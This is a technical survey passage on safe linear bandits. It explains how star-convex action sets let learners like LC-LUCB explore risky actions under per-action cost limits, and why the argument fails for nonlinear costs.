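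In this version, the learner already knows the costs inside the set perfectly, so more data on those actions cannot help. The learner can avoid this problem with either a more restrictive cost model, which can rule out the candidates that make an outside action look dangerous, or additional actions that are certain to be safe and whose costs depend on the same unknown quantities.

Adding one action to the repaired example shows the second way. The learner can now also choose (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two. Its cost is half the second weight, so the cost is at most 0.5 and the learner can play it immediately. If the second weight is 0.1, about 38 plays are typically enough to show with 95 percent confidence that (0, 1) is safe. Each play loses 0.5 compared with the best action, for a total regret of about 19. With only the original two actions, the regret over 1,000 rounds was at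 least 950.

These three actions do not form a star-convex set, since most of the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is missing. The two-action example therefore shows only that some condition on the costs or the available actions is required, although Shi and colleagues cite it as showing that star-convexity is required.

The missing points matter when an action's cost is close to the limit. If the second weight were 0.49, the learner would need about 60,000 plays of the halfway action to show that (0, 1) was safe, and would lose about 30,000 in reward. With the whole segment available, it could move closer to (0, 1) as its estimate improved. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove sublinear regret for some sets with gaps, but they require the set to contain actions close to the safe action in every direction. For any action whose cost is just within the limit, the set must also contain part of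 the segment leading from that action back towards the safe one.

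## How star-convex action sets make safe learning possible in linear models

With linear costs, a learner can test a risky action by first playing a safe action whose cost depends on the same unknown weights. A star-convex action set always contains such actions. If it is star-convex around the safe action x0, then for every action x it also contains

x_γ = (1 − γ)x0 + γx, for every γ between 0 and 1.

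The points x_γ make up the segment from the safe action x0 to x. When γ is small, x_γ is close to x0. As the learner becomes more certain about the cost of x, it can increase γ.

### Which action sets qualify

Take "no drug" as the safe action, and let an action's features be the amounts of each drug.

| Available actions | Star-convex around "no drug"? |
|---|---|
| One drug at any dose from zero to full | Yes |
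| Ten drugs in any combination of doses | Yes |
| Ten drugs at any dose, but never two together | Yes |
| No drug, or one drug at three fixed strengths | No |
| No drug, or one drug at anything from half to full dose | No |

Every convex set that contains the safe action x0 is star-convex around x0, because a convex set contains the segment between any two of its members and star-convexity requires only the segments that start at x0. The third set in the table consists of ten line segments that meet at "no drug". It isn't convex, because the midpoint between full doses of two drugs is a combination, which the rules forbid.

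Whether a set is star-convex depends on the chosen centre. The ten spokes are not star-convex around a full dose of the first drug, because the segment from there to a full dose of the second passes through combinations of the two drugs, which are not in the set.

The safe action may also be a standard treatment, and x_γ then replaces a fraction γ of it with the new treatment. *Optimistic Algorithms for Safe Linear Bandits Under General Constraints* (Hutchinson, Zibaie and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner that knows the safe action's cost can shift the problem so that the safe action becomes the origin. Most examples below therefore use x0 = 0.

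### One round of LC-LUCB

Pacchiano and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called LC-LUCB, short for Linear Constraint Linear Upper Confidence Bound. The available actions may change from round to round, for example with each patient's characteristics. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It splits each past action into a part along x0 and a part at right angles to it. Since it knows that x0 costs c0, it can calculate the cost of the first part exactly and subtract it from the observed cost.
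2. It fits the remaining cost by regularised least squares, and separately fits the reward.
3. It builds a confidence ellipsoid around each estimate. The basic radius is β = R√(d log((1 + (t − 1)L²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ, where R is the scale of the noise, L bounds the length of the actions and S bounds the length of the weight vectors. The cost ellipsoid uses d − 1 in place of d, because the learner already knows the cost in one direction.
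4. It computes the pessimistic cost of every available action and discards those above τ. The safe action always remains, because its pessimistic cost is exactly c0.
5. It plays the remaining action with the highest value of ⟨x, θ̂⟩ + α_r β√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where θ̂ is the estimate of the reward weights.

The multiplier α_r in the last step makes the reward bonus larger than in an ordinary linear bandit, but the cost ellipsoid keeps its usual size.

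Step 4 alone guarantees safety, whatever the shape of the action set. Pacchiano and colleagues need star-convexity only to prove that regret is low.

### Going part of the way

Suppose the best permitted action x* has a true cost within the limit but a pessimistic cost above it. The learner can't play x* yet, but it can move from x0 towards x* until the pessimistic cost reaches τ. Along the segment,

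pessimistic cost of x_γ = (1 − γ)c0 + γ × (pessimistic cost of x*).

Setting this equal to τ gives the largest fraction that the learner can certify as safe:

γ = (τ − c0) / (pessimistic cost of x* − c0).

With c0 = 0 and τ = 0.2, a pessimistic cost of 0.5 gives γ = 0.4. If more data lower the pessimistic cost to 0.25, γ rises to 0.8. Once the pessimistic cost falls to 0.2, the learner can play x* itself.

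This argument relies on three facts.

Star-convexity guarantees that x_γ is in the action set. Without it, the learner might calculate that 40 percent of a full dose is safe but be unable to give that dose because the drug comes in only three fixed tablet strengths.

The pessimistic cost of x_γ lies on the straight line between the pessimistic costs of x0 and x*. The component of x_γ perpendicular to x0 is γ times that of x*, so its estimated cost and the width of its confidence interval are also scaled by γ. The cost of the component along x0 is known because the learner knows c0. If the learner had to estimate c0 as well, the pessimistic cost of x_γ could lie below this line but not above it.

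When x0 = 0, the reward of x_γ and the width of its confidence interval are γ times those of x*. Both rewards depend on the same weights in the same proportions, so playing x_γ also provides information about x*.

It provides less information than playing x* would. Each play of x_γ adds γ² times as much to the matrix Σ as a play of x*, so at γ = 0.4 the learner needs 6.25 plays to learn as much as from one play of x*. But γ rises as the data accumulate. Suppose x* has an estimated cost of 0.2, exactly at the limit, and a width of 0.3. Lowering its pessimistic cost from 0.5 to 0.25 means cutting the width to a sixth, which takes 36 times the initial information. If that initial information is worth one play of x* and the estimate stays at 0.2, the time this takes is:

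| What the learner plays | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| x* itself, if that were allowed | 35 |
| The furthest certified point in each round | about 74 |
| The point at γ = 0.4 in every round | about 219 |

So in this example, staying safe roughly doubles the time needed to learn the cost.

The factor γ² comes from assuming equally large noise at every point. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model, the noise shrinks in proportion to the dose's effect. Dividing an observed cost by that known effect gives an equally accurate measurement at every dose above zero, so a tenth of a dose is as informative as a full one. Their algorithm uses the ordinary reward bonus and still achieves regret of order d√T. It also starts with a dose above zero. If the mean cost of a full dose is known to be at most 1, then with τ = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and a noise scale of 0.2, the first patient can safely receive a dose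 with 20 percent of the full effect.

### Why the reward bonus must be larger

A learner that can explore x* safely may still not do so, because ordinary optimism keeps x* under consideration only while the learner can play x* itself. When the learner can go only partway to x*, the point it can reach may look unattractive.

Suppose x0 = 0 has no reward and the limit is 0.2. The learner has some data on x*, but its estimates are too pessimistic:

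| Action x* | True value | Estimate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Cost | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The pessimistic cost is 0.5, so the learner can play at most 0.4x*. With the ordinary bonus, the optimistic reward of that point is 0.4 × (0.85 + 0.15) = 0.40. Suppose another action y is orthogonal to x*, has a true reward of 0.5, and has a cost the learner has already certified as safe. Its optimistic reward is at least 0.5, so the learner chooses it. Playing y provides no data about x*, so the learner never returns to x* and loses 0.5 in every remaining round, even though all its confidence intervals are correct.

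Multiplying the reward bonus by 11 fixes this. The optimistic reward of 0.4x* becomes 0.4 × (0.85 + 11 × 0.15) = 1.0, which equals the true reward of x*. The learner may still try y for a while, but the bonus on y shrinks as it learns about y, and the learner then goes back to x*.

To see where 11 comes from, let w be the width for x* before any enlargement. The cost estimate can be too high by w, and the pessimistic cost adds another w, so the pessimistic cost of x* is at most τ + 2w. Therefore

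γ ≥ (τ − c0) / (τ − c0 + 2w).

Stopping at x_γ loses (1 − γ)(r* − r0) in reward, where r* is the mean reward of x*. After covering any error in the reward estimate, the enlarged bonus has at least γ(α_r − 1)w left over. This makes up for the loss if

α_r − 1 ≥ 2(r* − r0) / (τ − c0).

The width w has cancelled out. When the learner is very uncertain, it can only go a short way along the segment, but the bonus is large for the same reason. A fixed multiplier therefore works in every round. Since rewards are at most 1, Pacchiano and colleagues set

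α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r0) / (τ − c0).

The multiplier is 11 in the example above and 9 in the dosing trial with r0 = 0.20, c0 = 0.10 and τ = 0.30. A larger multiplier makes the learner slower to stop choosing poor actions. If the bonus is nine times as large, the width must shrink to a ninth to return the bonus to its ordinary size, which takes about 81 times as much data.

### How much regret remains

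With the enlarged bonus, the optimistic reward of the action played is always at least the true reward of x*, provided the confidence sets are correct. The regret in each round is then at most the difference between the optimistic and true rewards of the action played, which is at most (1 + α_r) times its width. Widths can't stay large for long, because each play shrinks the ellipsoid in the direction of the action. Adding them up gives

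Regret(T) ≤ (1 + α_r) β_T √(2Td log(1 + TL²/λ)).

Pacchiano and colleagues' theorem has α_r in place of 1 + α_r. Their proof leaves out the error in the reward estimate itself, which changes the constant but not the rate. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows as

(1 + (1 − r0)/(τ − c0)) · d√T.

The ratio (1 − r0)/(τ − c0) measures how much harder the constraint makes learning. It is large when the safe action earns little and its cost is close to the limit. The theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues shows that learning becomes harder as this ratio grows, although at one point they write that it becomes harder as the ratio shrinks.

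The constants in the regret bound are large. Suppose the dosing trial has two features, 10,000 patients and outcomes of 0 or 1, with λ = 1, δ = 0.05, and actions and weight vectors of length at most 1. The bound is then about 21,000, while giving everyone the safe dose has regret of at most 8,000. The bound doesn't improve on this strategy until there are roughly 100,000 patients. It implies that average regret eventually falls to zero, but it is too loose to predict regret in a trial of realistic size, which may be much lower.

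If the learner has to estimate c0 and r0 first, the added regret grows only logarithmically with T. With several constraints, the same proof works if the smallest safety gap replaces τ − c0.

#### What no learner can avoid

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For large enough T, every learner has a regret of at least

max( d√T / (8e²), (1 − r0) / (21(τ − c0)²) )

on some problem. The first term comes from ordinary linear bandits, so the dependence on d and T in LC-LUCB's bound is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The second term is specific to the safety constraint.

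The proof of the second term uses a problem in which the learner chooses probabilities for a set of arms, subject to a limit on the average cost. This is also a linear problem with a convex action set, since any mixture of two probability distributions is another distribution. The proof compares two environments that differ only in the mean cost of one arm, which is twice the safety gap above the limit in the first and one safety gap below it in the second. The learner wastes reward by playing this arm in the first environment or by avoiding it in the second. With noise of variance one, telling the two environments apart takes a number of plays proportional to 1/(τ − c0)².

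For d = 2, T = 10,000 and r0 = 0.2, the first term is about 3.4. The second term is about 1 when the safety gap is 0.20 and about 15 when it is 0.05. If the gap is only about 1/√T, the second term grows in proportion to T. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that learning is then impossible in the worst case.

The upper and lower bounds are still far apart. In the upper bound, a small safety gap increases the factor multiplying √T, so its effect grows with T, whereas in the lower bound it adds an amount that doesn't depend on T. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the squared gap in the lower bound is optimal.

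### Finding the best certified action

Step 5 of LC-LUCB can be hard to compute because it maximises a convex function, which can be intractable even in an ordinary linear bandit with a convex action set.

The problem becomes easy when the action set consists of a finite number of segments from x0, like the ten spokes. On each segment, the learner searches for the furthest point that passes the pessimistic test. The optimistic reward is convex along the segment, so its maximum is at one of the two ends of the certified part. The learner only has to compare the safe action x0 with one point per segment, which makes eleven candidates for ten drugs.

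The action set here is easier to handle than most convex sets, even though it isn't convex. If every combination of the ten drugs were allowed, the learner would have more ways to explore safely but could no longer find the best certified action by checking eleven candidates.

### Algorithms before and after LC-LUCB

#### Exploring first

Safe-LUCB, the 2019 algorithm by Amani and colleagues, requires a convex action set with the origin in its interior. It first explores by taking random actions from a small region around the origin, where the known bound on the weights guarantees safety. It then chooses optimistically among the actions it can certify as safe.

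How long the learner should explore depends on the slack of the best permitted action, which is how far its cost is below the limit. If the slack is positive and the learner knows it, the learner can certify the best action as safe after a number of exploratory rounds logarithmic in T, and total regret is of order √T. If the slack is zero, the learner may never certify the best action. After T′ rounds of exploration, it then loses an amount proportional to 1/√T′ in each remaining round. Total regret is roughly T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a run of a million rounds would start with 10,000 exploratory rounds and have a total regret of about 20,000, compared with 1,000 if regret were √T.

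Amani and colleagues left open whether their T^(2/3) regret rate could be improved. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, LC-LUCB, achieves √T without a separate exploration phase, but for a somewhat different problem. In Amani and colleagues' problem, the same unknown weights determine both the objective and the constraint, and the learner never observes the constraint's value. Pacchiano and colleagues note that their √T rate carries over to this problem only in special cases.

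#### Adding more noise to the samples

In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) let the learner observe a noisy cost after every action. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, draws random reward weights around the current estimate and plays the best action for those weights among the actions certified safe. It works on convex action sets that contain the origin and has regret of order d^(3/2)√T, the same as Thompson sampling without a safety constraint.

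Thompson sampling works only if the weights it draws are optimistic often enough. In early rounds the certified actions are all short vectors, so even weights that point in the right direction give them low rewards. Moradipari and colleagues compensate by enlarging the random draws by a factor of 1 + 2LS/τ. With L = S = 1 and τ = 0.2, this factor is 11, the same as LC-LUCB's multiplier when r0 = c0 = 0. In both algorithms, the factor compensates for the part of the segment that the learner can't yet play.

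Pacchiano and colleagues compare the two algorithms in simulations. In the first simulation, the actions form ten segments in ten dimensions, and the limit is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. LC-LUCB has lower regret at every limit while meeting the constraint, and both algorithms do worse as the limit gets tighter. In the second simulation, the weights and limits are random, and random segments approximate a ball. LC-LUCB again has lower regret in both five and ten dimensions.

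These tests are small, with ten runs per setting. The action with the highest reward has a cost of about 0.42 under the first simulation's weights, so the limit excludes it only when τ = 0.2. The segments also suit LC-LUCB because it can search them exactly, while Safe-LTS's regret guarantee covers only convex sets.

#### Choosing a direction first

A fixed multiplier such as 11 allows for the worst case and doesn't change as the learner finds out more. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) presents an algorithm, ROFUL, that avoids a fixed multiplier by being optimistic about cost as well as reward. ROFUL first picks the action with the highest optimistic reward among those whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit. This action may be unsafe, so the learner moves back from it towards the origin until it reaches a point that it can certify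 as safe, and plays that.

In the example with x* and y, the lowest plausible cost of x* is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2, so x* is a candidate, with an optimistic reward of 1. Unless y has a higher optimistic reward, the learner chooses x*, scales it back to 0.4x* and collects the data it needs without an enlarged bonus.

ROFUL's regret is also of order d√T. Hutchinson and colleagues compare its bound with that of a generic algorithm that uses a fixed multiplier, as LC-LUCB does. ROFUL's bound is smaller when the true reward weights are well below their assumed maximum and the cost limit is close to the largest possible cost. In 30 simulated problems with limits between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret. With limits between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but the fixed multiplier gave more consistent results.

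Thinking in terms of directions also gives better bounds in two special cases. In one, the best action is better than anything in another direction by a known amount Δ, so the learner can identify the right direction after a limited number of mistakes. It then only has to solve the one-dimensional problem of how far to go in that direction. The regret is of order d²/Δ + √T, so the number of features, d, has little effect on the regret in a long run.

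The other case is an action set made up of a finite number of segments. Hutchinson and colleagues' Safe-PE algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. During a phase, the learner plays the actions it is most uncertain about among those certified as safe. It then drops directions with low estimated rewards and extends the others as far as it can certify. One confidence interval covers a whole segment, because the estimate and the interval's width scale together along it. This reduces regret to order √(dT) when there are far fewer than 2^d segments. In a simulation with ten dimensions, however, ROFUL had lower regret than Safe-PE, even though ROFUL's bound is weaker.

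| Algorithm | Action set | How it explores | Regret, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | Convex | Random safe actions first | T^(2/3), or √T with known positive slack |
| Safe-LTS | Convex | Enlarged random draws | d^(3/2)√T |
| LC-LUCB | Star-convex | Enlarged reward bonus | d√T |
| ROFUL | Star-convex | Optimistic direction, scaled back | d√T |
| Safe-PE | Finite number of segments | Gradual elimination of directions | √(dT) |

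The same scaling works when the limit is more complicated than a single number. In Hutchinson and colleagues' 2025 version, each action produces several measurements, such as voltages at different points in a power grid, and together they must stay inside a known region. The region may be curved, and it need not be convex. It must be a union of convex sets that all contain the origin with some minimum margin m. If w is the width of the confidence intervals for an action that might be safe, the learner can always play at least a fraction

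m / (m + 2w)

of it. With m = 0.2 and w = 0.15, this is 0.4, as in the single-cost example. The measurements themselves must still be linear in the action.

### Star-convexity is sufficient, not necessary

The halfway action in the previous section showed that safe learning can work in a set with gaps, unless the best action's cost is too close to the limit. In one dimension, it is easy to calculate how much reward the learner can lose because of the gaps. Suppose the only actions are 0, 0.2 and 1, and each action's reward equals its number. The cost of action a is m·a, where the learner knows that m is between 0 and 1. The limit is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true m is 0.4.

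Most of the segment from 0 to 1 is missing, but action 0.2 costs at most 0.2, so it is safe from the first round. After n plays of it, the standard error of the estimate of m is

0.1 / (0.2√n) = 0.5/√n.

After about 100 plays, the standard error is 0.05. If the estimate of m is close to 0.4, it is about two standard errors below 0.5, and the learner can switch to action 1. The 100 plays incur a total regret of 80, and there is no regret after the switch.

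If m were exactly 0.5, action 1 would still be permitted, but the learner could almost never certify it as safe. It would keep playing 0.2 and lose 800 in reward over 1,000 rounds. With the whole segment available, the learner would lose only about 25 using the same two-standard-error rule.

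## Why the linear argument fails for nonlinear models

So far, the learner has moved gradually outwards from a safe action only when the cost was linear. Pacchiano and colleagues also study nonlinear rewards and costs, but only under the expected constraint, and they explain why in Remark 39. In the linear model, the learner learns about an action by playing points between it and the safe action. In their nonlinear model, the actions form a "formal action set", so an action can be any kind of object and the points in between may not exist. They conclude that their per-action results do not extend to nonlinear models, because some safe actions may be impossible to explore safely.

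They give no theorem or proof for this remark, and the linear argument can fail even when no points are missing. It also needs the pessimistic cost to change linearly between the two actions, and it needs playing the points in between to provide information about the action at the far end. A nonlinear model can break any one of these conditions while the others still hold.

### Actions with nothing between them

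Suppose a hospital chooses among three antibiotics, each at a fixed dose. It can't choose a treatment that is 40 percent of the way from one antibiotic to another. It could give one drug to 40 percent of its patients and another to the rest, but each patient would still face the full risk of the drug they received, so mixing helps only under the expected constraint.

Changing one text into another a word at a time produces intermediate versions, but even a small edit can change the cost a great deal. For example, deleting "not" from "do not double a missed dose" makes safe advice dangerous.

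*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) addresses this problem for actions represented as strings of zeros and ones. Its method assumes that changing one digit changes the cost by at most L. If a tested string has a cost s below the limit, every string within s/L changes of it is safe. With s = 0.2 and L = 0.3, this safe distance is two thirds of a change. The learner could move that far on a continuous set, but here it must change at least one whole digit, so it can certify only the string it tested.

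The method caps its estimate of L at the largest slack among known safe strings so that the search can continue, but the new strings are guaranteed to be safe only if the true L is no larger than the cap.

### A bump between two safe actions

The linear argument can also fail on a convex set, where every intermediate action is available. Let an action be any number a from 0 to 1, with a reward equal to a, a known safe action at 0 and a cost limit of 0.3. The mean cost is

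c(a) = 0.9 · exp( −(a − 0.5)² / 0.01 ).

This cost is almost zero at both ends and rises to 0.9 in the middle. It is within the limit when a is at most about 0.395 or at least about 0.605. Action 1 is therefore safe, and it has the highest reward. In a linear model, every action between two actions with almost no cost would also have almost no cost, but here the cost at the midpoint is three times the limit.

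Driving has costs of this shape. Roknilamouki and colleagues describe a car that must cross an intersection as another car approaches. It can slow down and let the other car pass, or accelerate and go first, but at speeds in between it may collide. In their example, a collision-avoidance module makes the in-between actions unavailable. The problem would be no easier if those actions were available but had costs above the safety limit.

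Now suppose the learner can't rule out a second cost function, which is the same up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.9:

| Action | Cost with a bump | Cost with a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.395 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.605 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

If the true cost is the plateau, every action above about 0.395 is unsafe, but the two functions are identical in the safe region on the left. By the same two-world argument as for unrelated arms, a learner that satisfies the per-action constraint leaves that region with probability at most δ, even when the true cost is the bump. In that case, each round it spends there adds at least 0.605 to its regret, so with δ = 0.05 its expected regret over 1,000 rounds is at least about 575.

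This happens even though the learner has only two candidate functions. Knowing that the cost is smooth does not help, because both functions are continuous and have the same maximum slope, about 7.7.

The same problem is easy under the expected constraint. The learner can play action 1 with probability 1/3 and action 0 otherwise, since the average cost is at most 0.3 with either function. If each observed cost is 0 or 1, two plays of action 1 distinguish the functions with about 99 percent confidence and take about six rounds on average.

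#### The reachable set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, give a formal description of the region that a learner can reach. They consider a function that must stay above a threshold, but their definition works equally well for a cost that must stay below one. Suppose the learner knows that the slope is at most L and can measure costs to within ε. Then it can certify action x from a safe action x′ if

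c(x′) + ε + L · |x − x′| ≤ τ.

Each newly certified action can serve as x′ in the next step. The reachable set contains every action the learner can certify by repeating this step any number of times.

In the bump example with ε = 0, the learner's first step from action 0 covers about 0.039. Its steps shorten as the cost rises, and it never gets past 0.395. Jumping from there to 0.605 would require a slack of about 1.6, but the slack is never more than 0.3. If the learner can measure costs only to within 0.05, it stops earlier, at about 0.387.

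Sui and colleagues state that no algorithm with this measurement accuracy can certify an action outside the reachable set. This is true for learners that rely only on the limit on the slope. A learner with a more detailed model may do better, and Sui and colleagues describe a variant of their algorithm, SafeOpt, that also certifies actions directly from the model's confidence intervals. Because the best action may be unreachable, they compare SafeOpt with the best reachable action. By that standard, a learner that always plays 0.395 in the bump example has no regret, although it earns 605 less reward over 1,000 rounds than it would by playing action 1.

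*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustic systems, shows the same failure in a simulation. The safe settings form two intervals, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and the best setting is 14. SafeOpt starts in the first interval, finds the best setting there, and never reaches the second. It could have found the overall best setting if its initial safe set had included points near 14.

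#### Almost separate regions

The learner can get stuck even without an unsafe gap. If the bump's peak were 0.28 instead of 0.9, every action would be safe, but to cross the peak, the learner would still have to show that the cost there is below 0.3. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a margin of two standard errors, that takes about 100 plays at the peak. If the peak were 0.299, it would take about 40,000.

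*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect for sets of safe policies. Its method requires policies to meet the limit with a margin, and a larger margin can split a connected set of policies into separate regions. The paper guarantees a nearly optimal policy only within the region the learner can reach from its starting point.

Some systems can search safe areas that are disconnected from the one they start in, because they can interrupt a dangerous trial. *GoSafe* (2021) does this for robot controller settings, using backup policies that keep the robot safe when it starts from a known set of states. This isn't possible in drug dosing, because a doctor can't interrupt the trial once the patient has swallowed a dose.

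### Safe actions that provide no information

The learner could get past the bump if it knew more about the bump's shape. Suppose it knew the height and width but not the centre. As it moved right from 0, the rising cost would reveal the centre, and the learner could then skip the unsafe region and play action 1. When the cost can also be a plateau, the learner cannot safely skip ahead, because no safe action provides information about the cost on the other side.

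A simpler cost function shows this problem separately. Let the cost be a toxicity score with mean

c(a) = max( 0, k(a − 0.5) ),

where the learner knows only that k is between 0 and 10. The limit is again 0.3 and the reward is again a. This cost never bulges above the straight line between the safe action and any other action, so intermediate actions are no more dangerous than a linear model would predict. But every action up to 0.5 has zero cost whatever the value of k. The learner could play these actions a million times without learning anything about k.

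The formula from the linear argument keeps the learner in this uninformative region. The pessimistic cost of action 1 is 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the formula lets the learner move 0.3/5 = 0.06 of the way from 0 to 1. Action 0.06 is safe, but playing it never lowers the pessimistic cost of action 1, so the formula never allows a larger step.

A learner that works with the actual set of candidate functions can do better. Even if k = 10, the cost reaches the limit only at 0.53, so all actions up to 0.53 are safe from the start. Those between 0.5 and 0.53 provide a little information about k. As the largest plausible k falls, the learner can safely try larger actions, which are more informative because the cost there depends more strongly on k.

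Suppose the true k is 0.5, so that action 1 costs 0.25. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a margin of two standard errors and estimates that happen to equal the true value, the learner needs the following number of plays to certify action 1:

| What the learner plays | Plays needed |
|---|---|
| Any actions up to 0.5 | Never enough |
| 0.53 in every round | about 4,400 |
| The furthest certified action in each round | about 27 |
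| Action 1 itself, if that were allowed | 16 |

The learner can solve this problem quickly only because it knows that k is at most 10. Without an upper limit on k, it could not certify any action above 0.5 and would lose 0.5 in every round.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove a related result for systems that move between states. The learner explores within a zone of states and actions where it can certify that it can stay safe forever. Once this zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if new data rule out some possible outcome outside it. The learner can collect data only inside the zone, so those data must also tell it about what happens outside.

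Yang and colleagues conclude that this requires some form of continuity, but their proof shows only that the information must carry over, and continuity is one way to achieve that. Sridharan and Yoo's learner works without continuity because the functions in its finite candidate set differ on actions already known to be safe. Continuity isn't always enough either, as the bump and the plateau show.

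### Nonlinear costs and nonlinear rewards

A learner that assumes a linear cost can choose unsafe actions when the true cost is nonlinear. If it measures the bump at 0.3, where the cost is about 0.0165, it would predict a cost of less than 0.03 at 0.5, where the true cost is 0.9. A learner whose confidence set contains the true function doesn't make this mistake, because the pessimistic test works for functions of any shape. But that learner may never certify that the best action is safe.

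A wrong reward model can invalidate the proof that regret is low, but it can't make an unsafe action pass the safety test, because the test doesn't use rewards. In the linear model, stopping at x_γ, the furthest certified point towards the best action, loses (1 − γ)(r* − r0) in reward. The cost of x_γ is uncertain by at least (1 − γ)(τ − c0), because its pessimistic cost is τ while its true cost is at most (1 − γ)c0 + γτ. A bonus equal to the cost uncertainty multiplied by (r* − r0)/(τ − c0) is therefore at least as large as the loss. The nonlinear algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues uses a bonus of this kind for randomised policies, with 1 in place of the unknown r*.

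With a nonlinear reward, the loss may be larger than the bonus. Suppose a drug's cost is m times the dose and the limit is 0.5. The true m is 0.4, but the learner knows only that it is between 0.3 and 0.6. The largest certified dose is about 0.83, where the cost could be between 0.25 and 0.5. If r0 = c0 = 0, the multiplier is 2, so the bonus is 0.5.

If the reward is proportional to the dose and equals 1 at the full dose, the partial dose has an optimistic value of 0.83 + 0.5 = 1.33. This is more than the full dose's reward, as the proof requires. But if the drug works only at the full dose, the partial dose has no reward and its optimistic value is only 0.5. If another drug is already known to be safe and has a reward of 0.6, the learner will always choose that one. It never finds out that the full dose of the first drug is safe, and it loses 0.4 per round.

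No patient receives an unsafe dose in this example, and a different algorithm could avoid the loss by giving the partial dose for a while just to learn its cost. That wouldn't work if m were exactly 0.5, because the learner could then almost never certify that the full dose is safe. Being limited to smaller doses hardly matters when the reward is proportional to the dose, since a dose just below the full one is almost as good, but the learner would gain nothing from getting close if the drug worked only at the full dose.

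### Changing the features

A common way to handle a nonlinear function is to describe actions by features in which the function is linear. For example, a cost that is quadratic in the dose a is linear in the features a and a². Linear regression then works, but the linear argument requires the set of feature vectors to be star-convex.

The set of feature vectors usually isn't star-convex. For example, if each dose a from 0 to 1 has features (a, a²), the feature vectors form part of a parabola. The point halfway between the feature vectors of doses 0 and 1 is (0.5, 0.5), but no dose has these features, since dose 0.5 has features (0.5, 0.25). In general, the feature vectors of a single adjustable dose form a curve, which is star-convex only if it consists of straight segments from the safe action. A finite collection of texts isn't star-convex either, because it has only finitely many feature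 vectors and a segment contains infinitely many points.

The bump and the plateau also become linear if each action has two features, its cost under the bump and its cost under the plateau. The true cost then has weights (1, 0) if it is the bump and (0, 1) if it is the plateau. As a goes from 0 to 0.5, the feature vector moves along the diagonal from about (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.9). As a goes from 0.5 to 1, it moves horizontally to about (0, 0.9).

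All the actions the learner knows to be safe lie on the diagonal, where the two sets of weights give the same cost. An action with features (0, 0.3) would show which weights are correct, because it would cost 0 with the bump and 0.3 with the plateau, but no such action exists. Playing action 1 with probability 1/3 and action 0 otherwise gives these features on average, which is why the expected constraint makes the problem easy.

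The same construction works for any finite set of cost functions, with one feature for each function. So requiring the cost to be linear in some set of features is a very weak condition. Safe learning also depends on which feature vectors the available actions have.

Some nonlinear models provide the feature vectors that the linear argument needs. In the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, a patient's possible feature vectors form a straight segment, even if the known effect g is a curved function of the dose.

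### How far Remark 39 holds

Pacchiano and colleagues are right that a safe action can be impossible to explore safely. Action 1 in the bump example is one. The example also rules out a general theorem guaranteeing low regret under the per-action constraint for every function class and action set.

Their explanation is too narrow, though. They note that intermediate actions may not exist and write that the per-action constraint would need "strong assumptions on the action set". But in the bump example, the learner fails even though the action set is the interval from 0 to 1, which is convex. Restricting the action set is therefore not enough without also restricting the cost function.

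The remark is also too broad if it means that no nonlinear model allows safe learning with low regret. The cost max(0, k(a − 0.5)) is nonlinear, but the learner can certify the best action after a few dozen rounds. The ordinary bonus still works for this cost because the regret calculation above doesn't require the cost or reward to be linear. It requires the true cost to be on or below the straight line between its values at the safe action and the best one, and the reward to be on or above the corresponding line for reward.

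Dragazis and Pacchiano, one of whom also helped write the remark, prove a regret bound for costs that depend nonlinearly on the patient's characteristics, as long as the known dose effect multiplies the whole cost. The bound holds even under their stricter limit on observed costs.

More recent results for general classes still constrain the average. Hu and colleagues require the class of cost functions to be convex, so any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. This doesn't restrict the shape of each function. The bump, the plateau and all their weighted averages form a convex class, and for a finite set of actions Hu and colleagues' theorem gives regret of order √T under the expected constraint. A learner under the per-action constraint still has worst-case regret proportional to T if the set includes 0 and 1 but no safe action that distinguishes the bump from the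 plateau.

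## Assumptions that allow safe exploration of nonlinear costs

In the bump and plateau examples, the learner fails because it knows too little about the cost to infer from the safe actions it can play which other actions are safe. A more specific assumption about the shape of the cost can make this inference possible.

### A known curve applied to a linear score

Trial statisticians often model risk as a logistic function of a score:

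c(x) = σ(⟨x, μ*⟩), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

In this generalised linear model, the learner knows the curve σ but not the weights μ*. Since σ always increases, a limit on the cost is also a limit on the score. With a risk limit of 0.30, an action is safe exactly when its score is at most −0.85.

The score is linear, so the argument for star-convex sets applies to it. Suppose the safe dose has a risk of 0.10 (a score of −2.20) and a better dose has a pessimistic risk of 0.60 (a score of 0.41). The learner can go

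γ = (−0.85 + 2.20) / (0.41 + 2.20) ≈ 0.52

of the way to the better dose. If the cost itself were linear, the fraction would be 0.40. The curve also rules out bumps, because the score of every intermediate action lies between the scores at the two ends.

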